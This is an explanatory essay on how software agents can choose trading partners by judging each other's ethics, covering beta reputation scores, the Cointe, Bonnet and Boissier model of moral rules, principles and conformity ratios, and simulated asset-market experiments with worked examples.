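# Choosing partners by their ethics when agents hold different moral theories

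## Choosing partners by performance and by ethics

Partner selection is the problem of deciding with whom to trade, share, delegate or form a group. For example, suppose a client is choosing between two stockbrokers, Alder and Birch. Alder has satisfied its customers in 18 of its last 20 dealings, and it buys any stock that is rising, including coal mines and arms makers. Birch has satisfied its customers in only 14 of its last 20, partly because it turns down profitable trades that it considers harmful. The client will choose Alder if she looks only at results, but if she also cares what her money is invested in, she has to look at what each broker bought and sold and ask whether each trade was right.

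Computer scientists study the same choice among programs. An agent is a program or person that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents in a shared environment, where one agent's actions affect the others. Much of the earlier work on ethical agents dealt with a single agent and its own decisions. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2020) set out to remove this limitation in *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems*. A trading program may follow the principles of responsible investment and still have no way to tell whether the programs it deals with do so. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2018) add in *Building ethical collectives*, a report from the French research project ETHICAA, that anyone can measure an investment fund's returns, but its ethical quality depends on the values of whoever is judging it.

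### Trust, image and reputation

Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, uses an example to distinguish two of the meanings of "trust". During a fire drill, a man refuses to abseil from a third-floor window on a rope that looks old and worn, because he thinks it might break. Later the house is on fire and the rope is the only way out, so he uses it. He is now willing to depend on the rope, although his estimate of its reliability has not changed. Jøsang calls the estimate reliability trust and the willingness to depend on the rope decision trust.

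Partner selection depends on decision trust. Boissier and colleagues adopt a similar definition of trust, as a disposition to cooperate with another agent. The distinction allows for a client who has no doubts about Alder's competence but still declines to hire it.

One basis for a disposition to cooperate is an image, which is one agent's (the judge's) own evaluation of another. In *Repage*, a computer model of partner selection in a marketplace, Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) describe an image as a belief that rates another agent well or badly against a norm, a standard or a skill. Alder does well on skill, but a judge might prefer Birch on norms and standards. The notion of an image does not favour either kind of measure.

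Often a judge has seen too little of a candidate to form a reliable image, so it turns to reputation, an evaluation built from the views or reports of several others. Sabater and colleagues define reputation more narrowly, as a belief about what people generally say of the target. An agent can hold such a belief, and pass it on, without sharing the opinion: "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater." Image and reputation can therefore conflict. The agent in Sabater and colleagues' model tracks both but gives more weight to its own experience.

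### Scoring performance

Performance-based reputation is an estimate, from one's own dealings or from others' reports, of how well an agent does what it is engaged to do. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to compute it that many later systems share. Let r be the number of satisfactory dealings with an agent and s the number of unsatisfactory ones. The estimated probability that the next dealing will be satisfactory is

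(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from treating each dealing as a trial with an unknown chance p of going well, and assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any dealing. After r good dealings and s bad ones, p has a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the formula gives its mean. A complete stranger scores 1/2. Alder, with 18 good dealings in 20, scores 19/22, or 0.86, and Birch scores 15/22, or 0.68. Alder's score is closer to one half than the raw success rate of 0.90, but this difference shrinks as the record grows. With 180 good dealings in 200, the score would be 0.896.

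A mean score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A partner with one good dealing out of two and a partner with 100 out of 200 both score 0.5, but the standard deviation of the distribution is about 0.22 for the short record and 0.04 for the long one. A careful client would therefore want to see the distribution as well as the score.

Jøsang and Ismail add several refinements to this. A half-satisfied customer can add 0.5 to both r and s, and a large transaction can carry more weight than a small one. They pool reports from several customers by adding up the r's and the s's, after reducing the contribution of customers who have a poor reputation themselves. Old feedback can also count for less. If every earlier report loses a tenth of its weight whenever a new one arrives, r can never exceed 10, so even a broker with a perfect record can score at most 11/12, about 0.92.

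This score depends partly on the raters' values. Jøsang and Ismail treat every reputation as a reputation in somebody's eyes and deny that an objective one exists. If Alder cheats a customer and the customer finds out, s goes up by one, so the score registers some wrongs. Jøsang describes reputation systems as a form of "soft security", by which the members of a community enforce their common ethical norms on one another. But a wrong affects the score only if a rater notices and minds it. A customer who is happy with the gains on a coal mine has no reason to complain about it, and the villagers living next to the mine file no rating because they never dealt with Alder.

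Manipulation and politeness can also distort ratings. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. Sabater and colleagues note that eBay's ratings have a strong positive bias, and suspect a "courtesy equilibrium" in which users rate each other too kindly for the ratings to mean much. A moral judge would handle the mutual praise better if it could observe it, but not the honest sales, which were right as far as anyone could tell. Any method that relies on past conduct, whether it counts satisfied customers or right actions, can be fooled by someone who behaves well before cheating.

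### What a moral theory contains

To judge whether a trade was right, an agent needs a moral theory, meaning the values, rules and principles it uses to tell right actions from wrong ones. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), an earlier ETHICAA report, divides such a theory into two parts. The theory of the good defines which actions or states are moral or immoral, as in "lying is evil". The theory of the right determines which action to take, given what is possible, desired and moral. In the report's example, a starving orphan takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is immoral according to the theory of the good, but some philosophers consider this theft acceptable because, under a theory of the right, the orphan's need may outweigh the immorality of stealing.

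The 2018 report illustrates the division with a small program named after Robin Hood. The program's theory of the good contains rules such as "giving to the poor is moral" and "stealing from the poor is immoral". It has two desires, to give money to poor people and to court Marian. Its theory of the right has one principle, that an action is right if and only if the agent can do it, wants to do it, and has at least one rule that marks it as moral. When Robin Hood can either give to a poor peasant or court Marian, it has to give, because no rule marks courting Marian as moral, even though courting her breaks no rule. A laxer principle, requiring only that an action not be immoral, would let Robin Hood do either without changing its theory of the good.

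Philosophers usually sort such principles into three families, and agents whose principles come from different families can judge the same trade differently. Suppose Alder has promised a client not to invest her money in nuclear power. It notices that shares in a reactor operator are rising, buys some for her, sells them a week later at a profit, and tells her the same day what it did.

A consequentialist agent judges the trade by the morality of its outcomes. It considers the trade right because the client is richer, no reactors were built as a result of the week-long holding, and nobody is worse off. A duty-based agent asks whether Alder respected its obligations, and considers the trade wrong because Alder broke a promise, regardless of the profit. A virtue-based agent asks which character traits the act expresses. Alder was honest in admitting what it did and greedy in buying, so an agent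 that values temperance above honesty will call the trade wrong, while one with the opposite ranking may be more forgiving. Boissier and colleagues mention this as a persistent problem for virtue ethics, since opposite actions can each promote a different virtue.

The duty-based agent and the temperate agent both condemn the trade, but they agree only by coincidence. If Alder had never made the promise, only the temperate agent would object, because it would still see the trade as greedy.

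### Facts, values and principles

Boissier and colleagues name three possible sources of disagreement when a judge concludes that another agent acted wrongly. The two agents may differ in their assessment of the situation, in their values (the theory of the good), or in their principles for settling conflicts (the theory of the right). The verdict alone does not show which of these they disagree about.

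Factual beliefs come first because they are the easiest to overlook. In one of the report's examples, an agent, Little John, gives money to Peter. Robin Hood, reasoning from its own beliefs, finds that the gift was not a right action and judges Little John unethical. When Robin Hood judges again using the same moral theory but Little John's beliefs, in which Peter is poor, it approves.

Agents can agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor. Another agent, Friar Tuck, thinks it immoral to steal from anyone. If Little John robs a rich man in front of Friar Tuck, both know exactly what happened, but they judge it differently. Agents can also disagree when they hold the same values. The 2017 report cites psychologists who regard basic human values as few and nearly universal, while the relative importance people attach to them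 varies with context. Two clients may both care about the environment and cheap electricity but disagree about which matters more.

That leaves the principles agents use to decide when moral reasons conflict. Two brokers might agree that a company runs nuclear plants and publishes honest environmental reports, and that the plants count against buying its shares while the reports count in favour. They could still disagree about the trade if one thinks a single reason against it rules it out and the other thinks a single reason in favour is enough. In Boissier and colleagues' simulated asset market, buying shares in a nuclear producer can likewise come out as both moral and immoral, so the trading agents need a principle to decide.

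A judge may give another agent a bad verdict because the two disagree about facts, values or principles. Better information can settle a disagreement about facts, sometimes by showing that the judge was wrong. A judge who mistakes such a disagreement for a clash of values will reject a partner whose values it shares. If the disagreement is about values or principles, more information about the case may change nothing. To tell which kind of disagreement it is, the judge usually needs some access to the other agent's beliefs or rules, which agents may be unable or unwilling to provide.

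Conduct alone can also mislead in the other direction. When Little John sees Friar Tuck decline to take poor people's money, it can confirm that Tuck respects the rule about the poor, but it cannot learn that Tuck's rule is broader than its own. Agents may look like moral allies for a long time because they have not met anyone rich, the case in which their rules differ.

### What moral judgement adds and what disagreement costs

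The first question for anyone who would choose partners by their ethics is what moral assessment adds to a good performance score. Jøsang reports that the economist Williamson argued in 1993 that models of economic exchange should do without the notion of trust, because reliability, utility and risk already serve the same purpose. A sceptic could make a similar argument against using an ethical image, which is a judge's evaluation of how far another agent's actions were right by the judge's own moral theory. A client who dislikes coal, the sceptic could say, can mark every coal trade "unsatisfactory" and let the beta formula compute the score.

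A moral judge, however, also considers the villagers' interests, even when every customer is content. Picking a partner is also itself an action. Boissier and colleagues observe that one may think it unethical to delegate a task to an agent known for unethical conduct. Someone who thinks so has a reason to avoid Alder even if Alder never fails a customer.

Moral disagreement also has disadvantages. In the broker example, the client who picks Birch on moral grounds accepts an estimated chance of a satisfactory dealing that is 0.18 lower. Strict judges will find fewer partners they can accept. Disagreement also makes pooled reports, on which reputation depends, less informative. Suppose two honest judges watch the same ten trades by Birch, and one approves of eight while the other approves of two. Adding their counts gives r = 10 and s = 10, and a score of 0.5, which is the score the formula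 assigns to a complete stranger. The score should be 0.75 for a client who shares the first judge's ethics and 0.25 for one who shares the second's.

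## How the asset market model turns judged trades into trust

A judge needs a procedure for deciding which trades were right before it can approve of eight of Birch's ten trades, or of two. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes how an agent can reach a verdict on a single action, its own or another agent's. In *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, the same researchers then gave the procedure to programs that trade shares, which used it only to choose their own trades. They added the step from verdicts to trust in *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique* (2017), and Boissier and colleagues explained it in full in their 2018 report.

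The judge first works out which actions would have been right for it to take at the moment of the trade. If the other agent's trade is among those actions, the judge counts it as right. The share of right trades determines the judge's image of the other agent, and a good enough image leads to trust.

### Beliefs, desires and possible trades

The agents have a belief-desire-intention design, a common way of programming agents to make choices based on explicit lists of beliefs and desires. Every minute, each agent in the simulated market receives the number of shares traded for each company, the average price over the last 20 minutes and the last 40, and a measure of how widely prices varied. It also starts with some beliefs about the companies, for instance that the French electricity producer EDF runs nuclear plants and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, carries the FSC label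 for responsible forestry.

The agent uses these beliefs to form a set A_c of the trades it can make, given the cash and shares it holds. A second set, A_d, contains the trades it wants to make, which it chooses by betting on trends. It wants to buy if the 20-minute average price is above the 40-minute average, and to sell otherwise. When the price is more than two standard deviations from the 20-minute average, the agent wants the opposite, because it takes such a move as a sign that the trend is about to reverse.

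An agent can lack any desire for an action without having anything against it. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), the longest account of the judgment process, calls an action undesirable only if the agent wants the action or its consequences not to happen. As described there, the trend rule produces only desires to trade, so buying a falling share is neither desirable nor undesirable.

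### Value supports and moral rules

The agent's theory of the good has two layers, value supports and moral rules. A value support, written ⟨⟨α, w⟩, v⟩, means that doing action α in situation w promotes the value v. For example, giving money to someone who is poor promotes generosity.

The main value in the market is "environment", which has three narrower values under it: promoting renewable energy, reporting on environmental impact, and fighting climate change. Trading shares in a company with the FSC label supports environmental reporting. Trading shares in a nuclear producer such as EDF supports fighting climate change but goes against promoting renewable energy. "Trading" covers both buying and selling, so an agent that sells its EDF shares is judged the same as one that buys more. This seems odd when an agent sells nuclear shares for moral reasons.

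Value supports can also cover how an agent trades. In one example from Cointe and colleagues, buying a share whose price swings beyond a set limit counts against the value of carefulness.

A moral rule ⟨w, o, m⟩ gives a valuation m to an action or value o in a situation w. The valuation comes from an ordered scale, such as immoral, amoral, moral. The market agents have a rule that acting in line with "environment", or with one of the narrower values under it, is moral. To call any trade immoral, they also need a rule that acting against these values is immoral. Each agent uses its rules to form a set A_m of morally rated actions, in which Legrand trades are rated moral and EDF trades are rated both moral and immoral.

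All the agents use the same value names and valuation scale, but each can have its own supports and rules. For example, an agent that doesn't accept that nuclear power helps the climate will consider EDF trades simply immoral.

### Principles in order of preference

The theory of the right consists of ethical principles and a ranking of them. A principle takes an action and returns "right" or "wrong", depending on whether the action is possible, desired and moral. In the 2016 market paper, the agents have three principles, ranked in this order:

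- perfectAct: it is right to do something possible, desired and moral, provided that it is not also immoral.
- desireNR: it is right to do something possible and desired that is not immoral.
- dutyNR: it is right to do something possible and moral that is neither immoral nor undesired.

An action belongs to A_r, the set of rightful actions, if it satisfies one of these principles and no available action satisfies a higher one. Whether an action is right therefore depends on the alternatives. In Cointe and colleagues' example of the orphan who steals an apple out of hunger, the theft becomes wrong if he can get the apple honestly.

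Ranking desireNR above dutyNR matters when an agent has no perfect trade to make. The agent must then choose a trade it expects to profit from over a moral trade it does not want to make, even if no moral rule favours the profitable one. The 2016 version of the Robin Hood program ranks duty above desire, so it has to give to a poor man even when it would rather steal from the rich Prince John and none of its rules forbids the theft.

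Two actions can also tie under the highest principle, in which case the next principle can decide between them. Cointe and colleagues adapt an example from Benjamin Constant's criticism of Kant, in which a killer asks a homeowner where his intended victim is hiding. The owner can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. The owner's highest principle is the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts with bad side effects if the person does not intend those effects. They judge that telling the truth and refusing to answer both satisfy this doctrine, but lying does not. The owner's next principle is to avoid whatever a moral rule forbids. Telling the truth would break the rule about preventing murder, so refusing to answer is the only right action.

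### Two wordings of perfectAct

The definition of perfectAct above follows the 2016 market paper, in which Cointe and colleagues require an action to be "possible, moral, not immoral and desirable". In 2018, Boissier and colleagues require only "a possible, moral and desirable action", and they also leave "not immoral" out of dutyNR. The two wordings give the same verdict on most trades, but not on one that is both moral and immoral, such as buying EDF when its price is rising. Taken literally, the 2018 wording makes this purchase right and means it satisfies even the highest principle, whereas under the 2016 wording it satisfies none.

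The 2018 wording is probably an abbreviation. In their 2017 French paper, Cointe and colleagues use the short wording in their prose, but their printed code for perfectAct still excludes immoral actions. The agents in their simulations also never traded EDF, as expected if the stricter version was in force.

### From verdicts to a conformity ratio

Let a be the judge and a′ the agent it observes. The behaviour b of a′ is the set of all actions that a′ carried out between times t₀ and t. An action α in b is ethically conforming if it belonged to the judge's set of rightful actions A_r when a′ carried it out.

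The judge computes A_r from three bodies of knowledge. Its contextual knowledge (CK) contains its beliefs and desires. Its goodness knowledge (GK) contains the values, value supports and moral rules. Its rightness knowledge (RK) contains the principles and their ranking.

Let EC⁺ be the conforming actions in b, EC⁻ the others, and EC the two sets together. The conformity ratio is

(sum of weight(α) over all α in EC⁺) / (sum of weight(α) over all α in EC).

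The function weight(α) is the importance the judge gives to an action, which may depend on how long ago it happened or on its consequences. The implementation weights every action equally, so the ratio is the proportion of observed trades that the judge considers right.

The judge can also evaluate actions by moral rules alone, without the principles. It selects a rule, or a set of rules ms, and a threshold mt on the scale of valuations. An action is morally conforming if its valuation under the selected rule or rules is at least mt. The ratio is the same as before, with MC⁺ and MC replacing EC⁺ and EC. A judge has only one ethical image of another agent over a given period, but it can have several moral images, perhaps one for honesty and another for care of the environment.

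Agents judge each other only on executed trades. When a buy order meets a sell order, the agents in the market receive a message and update their images of the parties to the trade. If a broker turns down a harmful trade, they have nothing to judge, so its restraint improves the ratio only by keeping wrong trades out of it. Agents also miss some misconduct, such as spoofing, which Cointe and colleagues mention as one of the harmful practices that automated trading has brought to markets. A spoofer places orders to mislead other traders and cancels them before anyone accepts, so there is no executed trade to judge.

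### From the ratio to trust

The judge converts the ratio into one of three valuations. In the implementation, a ratio below 0.4 is improper, a ratio from 0.4 up to but not including 0.6 is neutral, and a ratio of 0.6 or more is congruent. Boissier and colleagues call these cut-offs arbitrary. When they illustrate the definitions, they instead require a ratio of at least 0.75 for an agent to count as congruent.

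The resulting image is a belief of the form ethical_image(a′, a, cv, t₀, t). It records the agent under judgment, the agent whose knowledge served as the standard, the valuation cv, and the period. A moral image also records the rules ms and the threshold mt.

The last step is a trust function. The ethical trust function takes an agent a′ and returns true or false, according to whether the judge trusts a′ to behave rightly in general. The moral trust function takes a′, ms and mt, and returns true or false for that set of rules only, so a judge can trust an agent to be honest without trusting it to care for the environment. Boissier and colleagues leave both functions for the designer to define. In their own program, the judge adds a trust belief when an agent's image reaches the judge's threshold on the scale of valuations.

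This conversion discards much of the information in the ratio. When the threshold is set to congruent, the judge trusts an agent with a ratio of 0.6 as much as one with a ratio of 1. The published plan for building trust only adds trust beliefs, so the judge needs a separate plan to withdraw trust from an agent whose conduct has worsened.

### Ten trades by Birch

Suppose another trading agent, Cedar, observes ten trades by Birch. Cedar has the environmental rules described above and the three principles in their 2016 wording, and it weights all trades equally. It holds only cash, so it can buy shares but has none to sell. Besides Legrand and EDF, the market has shares in the hotel group Accor and the drug developer AB Science, neither of which Cedar's moral rules cover.

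| Trades | Prices at the time | Birch buys | Cedar's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | All four rising | Legrand | Right under perfectAct |
| 5 | All four rising | Accor | Wrong, because buying Legrand was better |
| 6 | All four rising | EDF | Wrong, because it is partly immoral |
| 7–8 | Only Accor rising | Accor | Right under desireNR |
| 9 | Only Accor rising | AB Science | Wrong, because it is neither moral nor desired |
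| 10 | All four falling | Legrand | Right under dutyNR |

While all prices are rising, Cedar wants to buy and has the cash. Buying Legrand is possible, desired and moral, so it is the only right action. When Legrand starts to fall, Cedar wants to sell it but has no shares. With no perfect trade available, buying Accor becomes right, because Accor is rising and buying it breaks no rule. At the end, when every price is falling, Cedar wants only to sell but has no shares, so none of the trades it wants is possible. The right action then depends on dutyNR, which makes buying Legrand right again, although Cedar expects no profit from it.

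Seven of the ten trades conform, so the ratio is 0.7. This makes Birch congruent under the implementation's cut-off of 0.6, and Cedar will trust Birch if Cedar's trust threshold is congruent. Birch falls slightly short of the illustrative cut-off of 0.75. Two more conforming trades would raise its ratio to exactly 0.75 (9 out of 12). If the next two trades didn't conform, the ratio would fall to 0.58 (7 out of 12), and Birch would no longer be congruent even under the implementation's cut-off.

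Details of Cedar's ethics that an outsider might consider minor can also change the result. If Cedar applied the 2018 wording of perfectAct literally, it would approve the EDF purchase, the ratio would rise to 0.8, and Birch would pass both cut-offs. If Cedar instead kept the 2016 wording but ranked duty above desire, as the Robin Hood program does, buying Legrand would have been right even while only Accor was rising, so the two Accor purchases from that period would be wrong. The ratio would then fall to 0.5, and Birch's image would be neutral.

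Cedar's moral and ethical images of Birch can rest on different trades even when their ratios are close. Suppose Cedar applies only the rule that acting in line with "environment" is moral, and sets the threshold at moral. The five Legrand purchases conform. The EDF purchase now conforms too, because it supports the fight against climate change, and all three Accor purchases count against Birch because the rule does not rate them as moral. The ratio is 0.6, which again counts as congruent.

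### Harmless trades that count as unethical

Two of the trades that Cedar condemned harmed nobody by Cedar's own standards. Birch bought AB Science while its price was falling. No moral rule forbids buying shares in this company, but Cedar would not have wanted to buy them at that moment. The purchase therefore failed desireNR, and it failed the other two principles because it was not moral. Birch may have known something about the company that Cedar didn't, or been willing to wait longer for a profit. Either way, a difference in trading strategy lowered Birch's ethical score.

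The purchase of Accor while all prices were rising failed only because Legrand was also available. Cedar considered the purchase possible, desirable and harmless, and would otherwise have approved it. Agents can also use the judgment process to choose their own next action, where it makes sense to look for the best one. It is a strict test of other agents, though, because it has no category for a trade that was acceptable but not the best. A judge could soften the test by approving any trade that satisfies at least one principle, and this purchase would then bring Birch's ratio to 0.8.

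The code in Cointe and colleagues' French paper would allow the same purchase. There, a better option defeats a trade only if the better option fails the principle that the trade satisfies. Every perfect trade also satisfies desireNR, so with these three principles a perfect trade can never defeat a harmless and profitable one. This looks like a mistake, since in the text they still rank actions in the strict order of the principles.

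Cointe and colleagues distinguish judgments by how much the judge knows about the other agent. Cedar's judgment is blind, because it uses only Birch's trades and Cedar's own beliefs, desires, rules and principles. In a partly informed judgment, the judge replaces some of its own knowledge with the other agent's. It can borrow the other's beliefs and desires, as Robin Hood borrowed Little John's beliefs to reconsider the gift to Peter. It can also borrow the other's values and rules, as someone does who judges a doctor by the medical code of conduct, or the other's principles. In a fully informed judgment, the judge borrows all of these to check whether the other agent follows its own ethics. This is useful for checking a fund against its publicly declared ethics, but it doesn't tell Cedar whether it agrees with those ethics, since Cedar would have to approve every coal trade by a broker that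 sees nothing wrong with coal.

More information can also lower an agent's score. By the time prices fall, Birch owns the Legrand shares it bought earlier. Selling them is possible for Birch, desired under the trend rule, and moral because of the label, so it would be a perfect trade. If Cedar judges Birch by Birch's holdings, it will conclude that Birch should have been selling Legrand throughout the second half of the record, when it was buying Accor, AB Science and more Legrand. Only the first four trades are still right, and the ratio drops to 0.4. In the blind judgment, three of Birch's trades passed only because Cedar had no shares itself and so could not have made the better trade.

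The AB Science purchase and the drop to 0.4 both count against using the ratio as a measure of Birch's character. A judge trying to learn whether a potential partner does harm should separate the moral part of a verdict from the part that depends on prices and portfolios. Moral images partly do this, since the judge can compute them without the principles. But when the threshold is set to moral, they penalise harmless trades for a different reason.

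### Moral rules about whom to trust

Once a judge has trust beliefs, it can use them in its own moral rules. Cointe and colleagues had already described a use for such rules in their 2016 market paper, where a fund manager in Islamic finance may both exclude companies that sell prohibited goods and prefer to deal with other Islamic agents. That preference is a rule about partners, and an agent can follow it only if it can tell which partners qualify.

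Boissier and colleagues describe several ways to connect trust and morality. A value support can be defined in terms of trust, so that delegating a task only to ethically trusted agents promotes the value of responsibility. A moral rule can also make one agent's duties depend on its trust in another. In their example, it is immoral to be dishonest towards an agent one trusts to be honest. The judge would establish this trust with a moral image based only on honesty rules, so a partner could earn honest treatment without sharing the judge's views on nuclear power.

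These rules can spread a disagreement from one agent to the next. Suppose Cedar's rules lead it to trust Alder, but another judge, Dogwood, has stricter rules and does not trust Alder. Cedar delegates a trade to Alder and considers this responsible. Dogwood applies its own trust beliefs, finds that Cedar has delegated to an untrustworthy agent, and marks Cedar down as well, even if it objects to nothing else Cedar has done. Dogwood could avoid this by judging the delegation from Cedar's point of view, but it cannot do this in a blind judgment.

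### Tolerance and forgiveness as settings

Building an image and deciding to trust are actions in this model, so agents can judge them too. Cointe and colleagues use "ethics of trust" to mean a set of moral rules about when it is right to trust someone, and suggest that it could express values such as leniency, intransigence and loyalty. Boissier and colleagues show how two such values could become settings of the model. They offer the rule "It is immoral to build trust without tolerance and forgiveness", citing the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh's work on the ethics of trust.

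A tolerant judge keeps the moral threshold mt low until it has seen enough of the other agent's actions to judge it fairly. This is useful because the conformity ratio doesn't account for how few actions the judge has seen. After an agent's first trade, its ratio is 0 if the trade was wrong and 1 if it was right. However, a lower threshold doesn't excuse actions that the judge's rules don't mention. Cointe and colleagues distinguish these from amoral actions, which a rule has marked as morally indifferent. If Cedar lowers its threshold from moral to amoral, Birch's Accor purchases still don't conform, because Cedar has no rule about them. Cedar would first have to adopt a rule that marks such trades as amoral.

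The threshold mt applies only to moral images. For ethical images, a judge can be more tolerant by lowering the ratio it requires for a congruent valuation, for example from 0.75 to 0.6. But tolerance also lets a bad partner keep its access for longer. If Cedar suspends its standards for the first 20 trades, an agent that plans to cheat and leave can do so in that time.

A forgiving judge gives the most recent observations the highest weights, so old wrongs gradually lose their influence. An agent that makes three wrong trades and then seven right ones has a ratio of 0.7 with equal weights. If the last five trades count double, its ratio rises to 12/15, or 0.8, and it passes the stricter cut-off of 0.75. The same weights also reduce the influence of past merit, so an agent that makes seven right trades and then three wrong ones falls from 0.7 to 9/15, or 0.6. Such a judge also does not distinguish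 an agent that has changed its ways from one that has merely had no recent opportunity to do wrong.

A severe judge might also use weights to reflect consequences. If Birch's EDF purchase was four times the size of each of its other trades, and Cedar weights trades by size, the ratio falls to 7/13, or 0.54. Birch's image then changes from congruent to neutral, although Cedar judges each of the ten trades as before.

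## What the asset market simulations tested

Birch's ten trades are invented, but Cointe and colleagues also ran the model on a simulated market. In the 2016 version, the agents used their ethics only to choose their own trades. In a later version, they also judged each other, so an agent's conformity ratio could be compared with its actual ethics.

### Two ethical traders in a crowd

The market uses an order book, a list of unmatched buy and sell orders sorted by price. When a new order has the same price as one on the other side, they trade up to the size of the smaller order, and the rest of the larger order stays in the book. In an example from Cointe and colleagues, one agent offers to sell 13 shares and another wants to buy 8 at the same price. Eight shares change hands, and the other five remain for sale.

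The 2016 simulation had three types of trader. Ten random traders per company placed orders at random prices and volumes to imitate the noise of a real market. Eight traders followed the trend rule and had no ethics. Two ethical traders used the same trend rule to form their desires, but then applied the environmental rules and the three principles. Every agent began with a random portfolio worth about 500 euros. Cointe and colleagues chose these numbers because they gave the traders enough opportunities without overloading a laptop.

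The published portfolio of one ethical trader, described as representative, tracks its holdings over time. The trader kept the same number of EDF shares throughout, as its rules and principles required, and traded Legrand shares most. It bought and sold other shares when they looked profitable and no moral trade was possible.

The trader's refusal to buy or sell EDF shares did not make its portfolio any greener, because it kept any nuclear shares it received at the start.

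In their 2017 journal article, Cointe and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with four companies, 50 random traders, ten profit-seeking traders without ethics and ten ethical ones. The table totals the trades from ten 30-minute runs.

| Company | Purchases | Sales | Share of all trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB Science | 6,242 | 5,928 | 23% |
| Accor | 7,665 | 7,349 | 29% |
| EDF | 0 | 0 | 0% |
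| Legrand | 12,948 | 12,284 | 48% |

The article gives 28% for Accor and 49% for Legrand, but the counts produce the figures above. The counts must cover only the ethical traders, because the random traders also dealt in EDF, and because purchases and sales would balance if the table covered the whole market.

The zero for EDF is easy to interpret, since a single EDF trade would have meant that the program was not following its own rules. The 48% for Legrand is harder to interpret because the article has no matching counts for the ten traders without ethics. If the ethical traders had divided their trades equally among the three companies they were willing to trade, Legrand would have had 33%, so the higher figure may reflect a strong preference. But Legrand's price may also have changed direction more often than the others, in which case any trader using the trend rule would have traded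 it more.

If the agents ran the printed code for ranking principles, with its apparent mistake, they had less reason to favour Legrand than the ranking of their principles suggests.

### When the agents judge each other

In 2017, Cointe and colleagues presented first results on judging other agents, using a simulated market with six assets and random starting portfolios. Boissier and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2018. The market contained random traders, some dealing in one asset and others in all six, and three groups of ethical agents, each group with its own theory of the good. The published graph tracks the ratios that one ethical agent computed for the others.

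Agents with the same ethics kept similar ratios. Some of the random traders stayed at exactly 0 or 1 because, with the assets they had to trade, they could do nothing the judge considered moral, or nothing it considered evil. All the other agents' ratios slowly settled at levels that depended on their conduct, and Cointe and colleagues describe these levels as consistent with each agent's ethical settings.

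A judge can therefore compute the ratio while the market is running, using only executed trades and its own knowledge, and the ratio distinguishes agents that follow different rules. This is a useful check on the software but not a surprising result, because an agent that applies a rule to every decision should look good to a judge that applies the same rule. *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* presents the scenario in its abstract as a proof of concept, which seems about right.

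The simulation also left out the candidates a judge would most need to recognise. Boissier and colleagues mention no profit-seeking traders without ethics in this market, so they don't show how the judge would rate a competent but indifferent broker like Alder. They also don't describe any agent that behaves well until others trust it and then cheats.

### Scores of 0 and 1 without a choice

The random traders with moral ratios of 0 and 1 had the most extreme scores in the market, although they made no moral choices. Suppose one random trader, Elm, can trade only Legrand, and another, Fir, can trade only EDF. A judge that considers nuclear power simply immoral gives Elm a ratio of 1 and Fir a ratio of 0. If the experimenter had swapped their assets before the start, their scores would have been swapped too, with no change to either program.

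The same thing can happen outside a simulation. A broker who runs a fund that may hold only renewable energy shares will get an excellent score from an environmental judge, whatever she buys for her other clients. The score predicts well what she will buy for that fund, but it is very weak evidence of what she would buy without the restriction, which a client needs to know before letting her invest freely.

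Random traders that deal in every asset can also score well. If a judge approves of trading four of the six assets and a random trader divides its trades equally among them all, the trader's moral ratio will settle at about 0.67. That is above the implementation's cut-off of 0.6, so the judge would consider the trader congruent and could come to trust it. To guard against this, a judge could calculate the ratio that choosing randomly among the trader's options would have produced, and give credit only for the difference. Elm and the trader with 0.67 would then both get no credit. But the judge would need to know which trades were open to the other agent, and a blind judgment uses only the judge's own options.

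Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model evaluates conduct without considering the intentions behind it. But a judge could discover the problem with Elm from its list of permitted trades, without knowing its motives, so the problem isn't really about intentions.

The score of exactly 1 is also odd because a random trader ignores trends, so it will often buy when the judge would want to sell, or when the judge's principles favour a different trade. If the judge had applied all three principles from the 2016 market, it should have counted some of these trades as wrong, even for a trader that dealt only in Legrand. Boissier and colleagues label the ratios in the graph "ethical", but they explain the extremes only in terms of moral and evil actions. The verdicts may have depended on the moral rules alone, or the judge may have had principles that gave little weight to desire.

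### How many trades a judge needs to see

Chance also affects the ratio. Suppose that Birch's true ratio, the one Cedar would arrive at after watching it for a very long time, is 0.7. If each trade independently has a 70% chance of conforming, the ratio after n trades has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed ratio. For an interval centred on 0.7 to stay above the cut-off of 0.6, this distance can be at most 0.1, which requires

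n = 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.1² ≈ 81 trades.

Cedar had only ten trades, so the interval is a rough guide. It runs from about 0.42 to 0.98, which covers most of the neutral range and nearly all of the congruent range.

The published program does not account for this uncertainty. An agent that conforms only half the time has a 38% chance of scoring at least 0.6 after ten trades, which is enough for a judge with its trust threshold set to congruent to trust it. After 81 trades, the chance of this mistake falls to about 4%.

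Even 81 trades may not be enough. If Birch's true ratio is 0.7, its observed ratio will be below 0.7 about half the time, and the interval will then usually include 0.6. Cedar would need about 165 trades to have an 80% chance of ruling out 0.6. Agents closer to the cut-off take many more trades to classify. With a true ratio of 0.65, the first calculation gives 350 trades instead of 81.

If the counts in the 2017 article cover all ten ethical traders, each made about 520 trades per half-hour run, so a judge could gather this much evidence, 81 trades, in less than five minutes. A broker who trades once a week would take more than a year and a half to make that many.

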